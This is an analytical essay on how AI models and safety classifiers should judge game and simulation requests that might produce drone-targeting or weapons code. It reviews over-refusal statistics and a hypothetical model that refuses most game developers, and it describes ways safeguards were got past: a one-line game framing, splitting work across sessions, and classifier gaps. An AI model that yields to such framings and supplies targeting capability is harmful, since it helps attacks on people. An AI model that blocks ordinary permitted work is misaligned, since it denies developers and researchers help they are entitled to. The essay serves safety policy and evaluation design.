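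Refusal rates on military questions vary widely between studies. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, used 221 questions that US Army veterans considered realistic and common. Of 31 general-purpose models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 66.7 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, 1.5 per cent. But the team chose questions that models were likely to refuse, and its company, EdgeRunner AI, develops military models, so it benefits if ordinary ones look unusable. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which used a different set of military questions, lists no refusal rate above 1.7 per cent. Those few refusals tended to concern serious matters that a soldier trying to follow the law would want to ask about, such as when soldiers may use force and how they must treat detainees.

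The two results are compatible because they come from different questions. Together they suggest that models answer most questions about military rules but refuse many that sound violent. Both studies mostly used models that companies have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date.

Anthropic's results for newer models show the trade-off. In its cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often. The classifier Anthropic added before bringing back Fable 5 blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. By contrast, Anthropic reports very little over-refusal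 by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on requests related to its general usage rules, users' wellbeing and bias, so over-refusal seems to affect mainly people in dual-use fields.

Robotics is one of those fields, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments unsure how AI affects national security may over-regulate research. An AI company that blocked everything related to pursuit or targeting would make the same mistake on a smaller scale. It would also hinder safety researchers, because a test of whether a model can write drone software is useless if the model refuses to try, and a capable model could look harmless.

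None of these studies measured how often models refuse game developers or robotics students. A rule based on function should help game developers, since the arcade missile passes with any plausible numbers. It would help robotics students less, because their code often has to do what a weapon's code does.

### Where judging by function works

The argument for deciding by function is strongest when an anonymous user requests nearly complete software that reads real sensors, commands a standard autopilot and does something few harmless users need. If the model would also do the job much better than free alternatives, its help would add a lot to what the user can do, and the claim that the software is for a simulator can't offset that. When the simulator supplies the hard part, such as a target's position, the same reasoning favours helping, even if the user gives no reason.

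Judging code by its function works poorly when a user divides a project into small pieces. Functions that find an object in a picture or turn a drone towards a point are ordinary. Each gives little uplift alone, but together they may form the tracker that the model would have refused to write. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their proposal, which considers one request at a time. Anthropic describes an Iranian user whose openly malicious requests Claude refused nine times out of ten, but Claude's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions.

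Function is also partly a matter of opinion. Linder and colleagues asked experts to rate two nearly identical requests for software that starts automatically, one on Windows computers and the other on a Cisco network device. Three standard ways of classifying attacks treated the two as the same, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier because it takes more skill, is harder to detect and has fewer legitimate uses. That is a good reason to judge requests by function rather than topic. But the experts disagreed about other requests, and a model that has to decide within seconds will disagree with them too.

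Uplift is the quantity in the formula most worth measuring. Companies can only guess at the share of harmful users, because those users hide their purpose, but they could measure uplift without identifying any of them. Researchers could give amateurs the same drone kit and a harmless task, such as following a cyclist round a field. Half the amateurs would use a leading model, and the other half would use only free code and open-weight models. If both groups did about equally well, there would be little reason to refuse such code to anyone. If only the group using the leading model succeeded, the case for judging by function would be much stronger.

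## Rules and safeguards for simulation requests

AI companies have written their rules on weapons without waiting for such an experiment. The rules have become more specific in the past year, but they still don't specify how models and classifiers should handle simulators.

### What the rules ban

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of its rules for using its models, which took effect on 12 November. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and some respond to weapons projects and other misuse that the company had seen over the past year.

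The weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now bans designing or testing weapons, arming drones, and developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) preserves the April wording, which used broader terms such as "weaponization and delivery processes". A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), describes the change as a wider ban. Whether the new wording widens the ban or clarifies it, it makes it harder to argue that a targeting program is exempt because it is only software.

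The policy doesn't mention simulators or games, and its weapons section neither exempts fiction nor rules it out as an excuse. Other sections do address fiction. For example, clearly disclosed fiction doesn't count as disinformation, but a fictional setting doesn't excuse sexualising children.

It still settles the easy cases. A missile in an arcade game isn't a weapon, so its code isn't weapons software. A simulator that tests guidance code for a real attack drone is software for testing a weapon, even if the user truthfully calls it a simulator. A student's pursuit program is harder, because whether it counts as weapons software depends on how someone plans to use it. The policy's computer security section is more helpful here, since it exempts research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. The weapons section has no similar exemption for robotics research.

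Another part of the policy covers hardware that acts on a model's output without human approval. If a drone controlled this way flies where people may be present, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it, and it must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Something other than the model must enforce limits such as speed and operating area. These are sensible precautions for a student's first outdoor flight, but they don't apply to code that a qualified person reviews before running it. A hobbyist who only pastes error messages back into the chat might mistake that for a review.

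OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a formal framework. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which cover such things as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm to people, rank highest, and neither an app's developer nor its users can override them. Guidelines, such as the one against swearing, rank lowest, and context alone can override them. The list of severe harms that models must never facilitate includes acts of violence and cyber, biological and nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention conventional weapons, though many uses of those are acts of violence.

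A game studio therefore can't switch off a root rule by instructing the model to treat everything as a game. But ranking instructions by authority doesn't show whether a claim that something is a simulation is true. If the code really can't do anything outside the game, it can't cause the physical harm the rule is meant to prevent. A model can do little to check whether that is the case, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model connected to another company's app can't even know whether the app has a separate end user.

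thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, outlines an earlier version that let models transform some restricted content, which would include translating a text that the user supplies. That is reasonable for text, since a translation usually adds little to what the user already has. It is less reasonable for code. If a user supplies a program that reads exact positions from a simulator and asks for a version that uses a camera, the "transformation" adds the hardest part of the tracker. A model should judge the code it returns, not the code it receives.

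Anthropic's guidance for Claude comes closest to a rule on simulation claims. It lets Claude decline a task that would be harmful enough if the user's claims were false, but Claude still has to work out what the requested code could do.

### Government contracts

A stated purpose counts for more when a government has signed a contract. Anthropic may agree to different limits with certain government customers if it considers those limits and the safeguards adequate. The same request could therefore break the rules if it came from a member of the public but not if it came from an air force with such a contract.

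Contracts can be vague too. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, OpenAI promised human control over weapons aided by its models only where the law, regulations or Pentagon policy require it, so the promise adds nothing where none of them does. OpenAI expected classifiers to help it check that customers met the conditions, but a source who spoke to The Verge doubted that classifiers could confirm the human's role. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz says nobody knows what Anthropic means by "fully autonomous weapons".

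The AI Now Institute sees only a superficial difference between autonomous weapons and software that advises a human, because people tend to trust a machine's advice. It also points out that Anthropic has put forward proposals for autonomous drone swarms. A company can refuse a hobbyist and bid for a military contract without contradicting itself, but then its rule is about who may build weapons, and it should explain why it trusts the military more than the hobbyist.

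CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes an argument that a company can keep its models out of weapons by running them only in the cloud. This makes it harder for a model to fly a drone directly, but it doesn't keep code the model wrote out of weapons, because a finished program no longer needs the model. Transformer adds that a cheap computer on the drone can make the split-second judgements while a large model does the rest of the work remotely.

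### Refusals, classifiers and partial answers

A model that decides for itself can consider the whole conversation, ask a question and suggest an alternative. But the user can try to persuade it, and in the target-marking tests one sentence about a game was often enough. A classifier that examines the code and ignores the explanation is harder to persuade. In the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor detected far more after Anthropic removed the model's remarks about a simulation.

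Classifiers work best on subjects that people rarely ask about in detail for harmless reasons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse, and early data suggest that it works well on real conversations. Drone software is harder to classify because film crews and armies use much of the same engineering. Anthropic therefore expects its weapons-development classifiers to be imperfect, but prefers to start with something and improve it.

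Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users send a million robotics requests, 100 of which are for weapons. A classifier catches 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only one flagged request in 112 will be harmful. Blocking all of them would annoy thousands of engineers. It would make more sense to send flagged requests to a stronger model or a person for a slower check. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this problem, since being blocked doesn't by itself mean that a user has broken the rules.

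Partial answers are a third option. OpenAI's models can respond to a harmful instruction with either a refusal or a "safe completion", which gives as much help as is safe. OpenAI introduced this approach with GPT-5 in 2025 to train models on the safety of their answers instead of their guesses about the user's intent. It suits simulation requests well because the harmless part of a program is often separable from the rest.

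A partial answer is safe only if the missing part is hard to add. A beginner would struggle to add vision to a pursuit program that has none, but anyone can take a camera tracker that stays ten metres behind its target and change the ten to a zero. A model asked for such a tracker therefore has to decide whether it would be willing to supply a version that reaches the target.

Companies can also loosen restrictions for customers they have verified. Anthropic names two such programmes in its policy, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but none for robotics. A roboticist whose work sets off a weapons classifier has no obvious place to apply. A robotics programme could register projects as well as people. A lecturer could register a course assignment once, so that 60 students wouldn't each have to prove who they were. Such a programme would still exclude hobbyists and people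 at institutions that the company can't easily check, and it would give thieves a reason to steal verified accounts.

The last tool is monitoring an account over time, which can reveal a project that looks harmless in each session. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a buyer for Russian defence customers whose price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches each looked mundane. Monitoring can also begin after a request is blocked. In May 2026 a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible. Although the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

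Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. The platform also used a service that doesn't retain conversations, so its activity would have been harder to investigate afterwards. Monitoring usually takes effect only after a user has received some help, and it requires the company to examine what its customers write. Of these tools, it works best against a project that someone has split into small pieces and worst against one complete program that a model writes in an afternoon.

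### Why no classifier stopped the target-marking tests

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development. In November Vals AI reported that no classifier had blocked any of its requests. Both statements can be true, because Vals AI asked models to find targets or people in pictures, not to write weapons software, and a classifier that detects guidance code might not flag a request to mark objects in an image. The tests also covered models from eight developers, while Anthropic's announcement concerned only its own models.

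Alternatively, the classifiers may have screened the requests and missed them, or they may not have covered the way Vals AI connected to Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap in coverage, in which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to send both kinds of request to the same Claude model through the same connection and see which got through.

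The new policy makes this gap more awkward because it explicitly mentions targeting. Marking people for an attack drone very probably breaks the rules. Vals AI wants AI developers to add safeguards and training for such tasks.

A classifier that examined single pictures would struggle to tell the battlefield survey from a mountain rescue. In the survey, the models reported whether they could see people and, in one version, also chose where the drone went next, and a rescue team might want help with both tasks. The whole series of pictures was much more revealing. A classifier that examined it could detect that it showed the casualties of one simulated strike after another and that nobody was being rescued.

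### Five questions about the output

A model can sort most simulation requests by asking five questions about what it is about to produce:

1. Does it read exact positions from a game or simulator, or does it use real sensors?
2. Does it command game objects or real actuators?
3. Does it fit a particular real vehicle?
4. Is it mainly useful for harming people?
5. Does it plan actions against real places?

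The first three questions help estimate uplift, because the answers show how much work remains before the output could run on a machine. The fourth helps estimate who is likely to ask for the output and how much harmless users would lose from a refusal. The fifth covers planning tools, which can contribute to an attack without running on a vehicle.

The third question needs some care because a policy that closely fits one racing drone may crash any other, which makes it more useful to someone who owns that drone but less useful to most people. The first question matters mainly for moving targets, because a building's position is on any map and free autopilots have long been able to fly to a mapped point.

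The table applies the questions to six requests.

| Request | What it reads | What it commands | Fits a real vehicle? | Mainly for harming people? | Real places? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade missile | Exact positions | Game objects | No | Only in the game | No |
| Enemy drones in a realistic game | Exact positions | Game objects | No | Only in the game | No |
| Student's pursuit policy | Exact positions, sometimes a camera | A simulated drone, perhaps later a real one | Sometimes | No | No |
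| Tracker for a real autopilot | A camera | A real autopilot | Often | Depends on what it follows and why | No |
| Target marking in "game" images | Pictures | Nothing directly | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Wargame with real coordinates | Stored data | Nothing directly | No | Depends on the data and the user | Yes |

### Requests that a game can satisfy

The model should write the code for the arcade missile in the developer's engine, including the explosions, without asking questions or adding a warning. Refusing would delay the developer without protecting anyone.

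A realistic game can include enemy drones without any vision software. The developer may ask for drones that search a village, spot the player, lose sight of them behind a wall and then work out where they went. This sounds worrying because it is close to how one might describe a real attack drone. But the game already stores the positions of the player and the walls, so it can check whether a straight line between drone and player is clear. The developer can then add a delay before the drone reacts and a deliberate error in its aim, so that the player has a chance.

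For most developers this version is better than one with real image recognition. It runs faster, is easier to adjust, and doesn't fail when an artist changes the colour of the player's jacket. The model can offer it without having to establish whether the developer is honest, because the program does everything an honest developer needs but works only where a computer already knows every position.

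A few game developers want a computer player that sees only the screen, and a few connect a flight simulator to real autopilot software. Their code could do more outside the game than most game code, so the model should treat it as it would a robotics project. The model should identify these cases from the code and what it connects to, since almost every game developer uses the word "realistic".

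### Requests that have to work on hardware

A robotics student often can't accept the game version, because the work has to fly on a real drone. Even so, exact positions are enough for more of this research than one might expect. Chen's and Tang's teams both flew real drones in pursuit experiments and used motion capture to supply the positions. A model can help with the reward, the training opponents, the randomisation and the transfer to a laboratory drone without writing anything that finds a target by sight.

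If the assignment is about vision, the model can help the student write software that tracks a coloured ball or a second drone with a printed marker. This teaches most of the same skills, and software that recognises a marker is of little use against a person without one. The student could later replace the marker detector with a general one, so the substitution reduces the uplift but doesn't eliminate it.

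The model should only ask questions whose answers would change the code. For a drone simulation, it could ask what the drone is chasing, how it knows where that is, and what should happen when it gets close. A student can answer these in a minute. Asking whether the user is really a student is less useful, because anyone can say yes.

The model should decline to make the drone pick out people to hit, whatever the course is called. This approach most hinders researchers who study how to stop hostile drones, since some interceptors have to collide with their targets. Their work is legitimate, but a program that rams a drone may need only modest changes to ram a person. A company should offer these researchers verified access for robotics, ideally limited to one laboratory and one project.

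For the real autopilot's tracker, the answer to the first two questions is yes, so the claim that it is for a simulator should make almost no difference. But the model shouldn't necessarily refuse. The earlier calculation favoured refusing if one in 100 of the people who asked were harmful, and helping if only one in 10,000 were. The proportion is probably nearer one in 10,000 among people who want to film themselves cycling, but it may be well above one in 100 among people who want the aircraft to fly at full speed into a vehicle that someone has selected on a screen.

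For the cyclist, the model can write the tracker and include an obvious way for the operator to take over, a limited flying area and a plan for when the camera loses sight of the bicycle. It should also ask whether the person on camera has agreed, because Anthropic's policy bans tracking people without their consent. A rescue team can't get consent from a lost walker, so a model that applied this rule literally would refuse to help find them. Here, too, it would help if the company could verify the organisation.

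The model should decline requests for a drone tracker that keeps closing in until it hits a person or an occupied vehicle, tells soldiers from civilians in order to attack them, or times the release of a load over a moving target. It can still explain in general terms how cameras and autopilots work together, as a textbook would. This rule will deny help to some honest people, including the occasional engineer who wants to test a defence against such drones and has no employer to vouch for them.

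### Pictures and maps of real places

A developer who asks a model to mark targets in pictures from their own game can usually export the name and position of every object in the scene instead, which gives perfect labels at no cost. These labels are also better than a model's guesses for training a computer player that sees only the screen. The model can therefore decline to mark the pictures and offer to write the export script.

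People who don't control the game, such as researchers who study how AI plays a commercial game, may not have that option because they can't get at its data. The model could help them with pictures that show the game's menus and scoreboard, or a fantasy world that nobody could mistake for a real town. It should decline to choose people or buildings to attack in realistic aerial pictures, because the same answer would be useful if the pictures were real. Some game researchers would lose a convenient tool as a result.

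Models may be able to check whether a supposedly simulated place is real. In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to work out where outdoor photographs from social media had been taken, without searching the internet. Across 6,000 photographs, Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, and it placed almost a quarter of them within one kilometre. A model that recognises a real town this well has good reason to doubt a user who says the town is invented. However, all the photographs were real and most were unlike drone footage, so the test doesn't show how often a model would mistake a realistic game for a real place.

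Anthropic's policy also bans using its models' outputs to train other AI models without permission. It gives copying Claude as an example, but the wording also seems to cover using Claude's labels to train a small targeting system. Since it seems to cover a student who uses those labels to train a harmless detector too, the rule is too broad to single out weapons work.

A wargame is an exercise in which people or computers play out a conflict to see where decisions lead. Many wargames use real maps, and a game about a historical battle would be poor without them. A model can help with the rules, turn order, supply lines and method for deciding who wins a fight. It can use historical numbers or invent ones that make the sides evenly matched.

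Simulation requests are harder to handle when they involve real places that somebody could attack soon. A model should decline to rank current air bases by vulnerability, estimate the real range of the radars around them or assign aircraft to strike them. If the user wants to study how alliances react to a crisis, rough values work just as well, and the model can say so. A user who insists on current and accurate figures for each site is asking for something closer to an attack plan.

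The rule will sometimes hurt universities and research institutes, which run serious wargames that inform public debate about defence. Governments can get similar work done under contract, so the rule leaves outsiders less able than ministries to examine a possible war. That is an uncomfortable result, and companies could reduce the problem by giving access to verified civilian researchers.

Sorting by output is also least reliable here, because the user can add the real coordinates privately once the model has finished. The company's account monitoring might detect a user who later returns with questions about results for real bases, but it can't detect one who runs the finished program alone.

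### Testing a rule with matched requests

A company that adopts such rules needs to check whether its models follow them. One way is to write four versions of each project's request and compare the model's responses to versions that differ in only one respect. Two versions ask for code that reads exact positions from a game, and two ask for code that uses a camera and a real autopilot. In each pair, only one version claims that the project is a simulation.

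The table gives invented figures for the percentage of requests that each of three imaginary models answers in full. In this example, a model should refuse the camera requests.

| Model | Game code, no claim | Game code, claim | Camera code, no claim | Camera code, claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the claim | 60 | 98 | 10 | 85 |
| Reacts to alarming words | 20 | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| Judges by function | 97 | 98 | 8 | 9 |

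The claim hardly affects the second model, and it gives little harmful help. A tester who looked only at those two results would rate it about as highly as the third model, but it refuses four out of five game developers. Testers should therefore report separate scores for harmful help and over-refusal. Combining them would require deciding how many students it is acceptable to frustrate to prevent one attack, and readers could not see that decision in the combined score.

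To measure the effect of the claim, one can compare the answers pair by pair:

effect of the claim = (a − b) / n

n is the number of pairs, a is the number in which the model helped only when the request included the claim, and b is the number in which it helped only when the request left the claim out. If n is 200, a is 30 and b is 4, the claim raised the rate of help by 13 percentage points. Models often answer the same question differently on different days, so testers should also send some pairs of identical requests to see how much the answers change by chance.

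Detecting a small difference between two wordings takes many trials. The Minab tests used 32 separate trials for each wording. With that many, and a model that helps about half the time, the measured difference is uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 770 trials for each wording. Vals AI's largest differences were clear with fewer, but a company would need about that many to check whether an update has made its model slightly easier to fool. All three of Vals AI's settings also involved targets or people in a war zone, so they don't measure how often the same models refuse honest game developers.

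The grader should run the code instead of counting refusals, because a model can agree and produce code that doesn't work, or open with a refusal and then supply most of the program. For a game request, the grader can put the code into a small game and see whether the enemy behaves as the developer asked. For a camera request, it can connect the code to a simulated drone with a harmless target and measure how much of the task it completes. It should also try giving the code exact positions, to check whether the model has supplied the game version without saying so. If the project still works with that version, the honest user has lost nothing, and the answer shouldn't count as a refusal.

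Some tests should spread a project over several sessions, since a model that refuses to write a whole tracker at once may still write it in five parts. Others should run through the products customers use, with every classifier on, because testing the model alone does not check the safeguards around it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly warns that a military targeting model that does acceptably on a fixed set of questions may behave very differently in a real operation, where people have to handle thousands of its outputs under pressure.

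Companies should ask game developers and roboticists to write the harmless requests, because safety staff may not know what a normal one looks like. They should also keep some requests secret and replace them regularly. Otherwise AI developers could train a model on the published examples, and the model would learn to recognise the arcade missile request without learning why that request is harmless.
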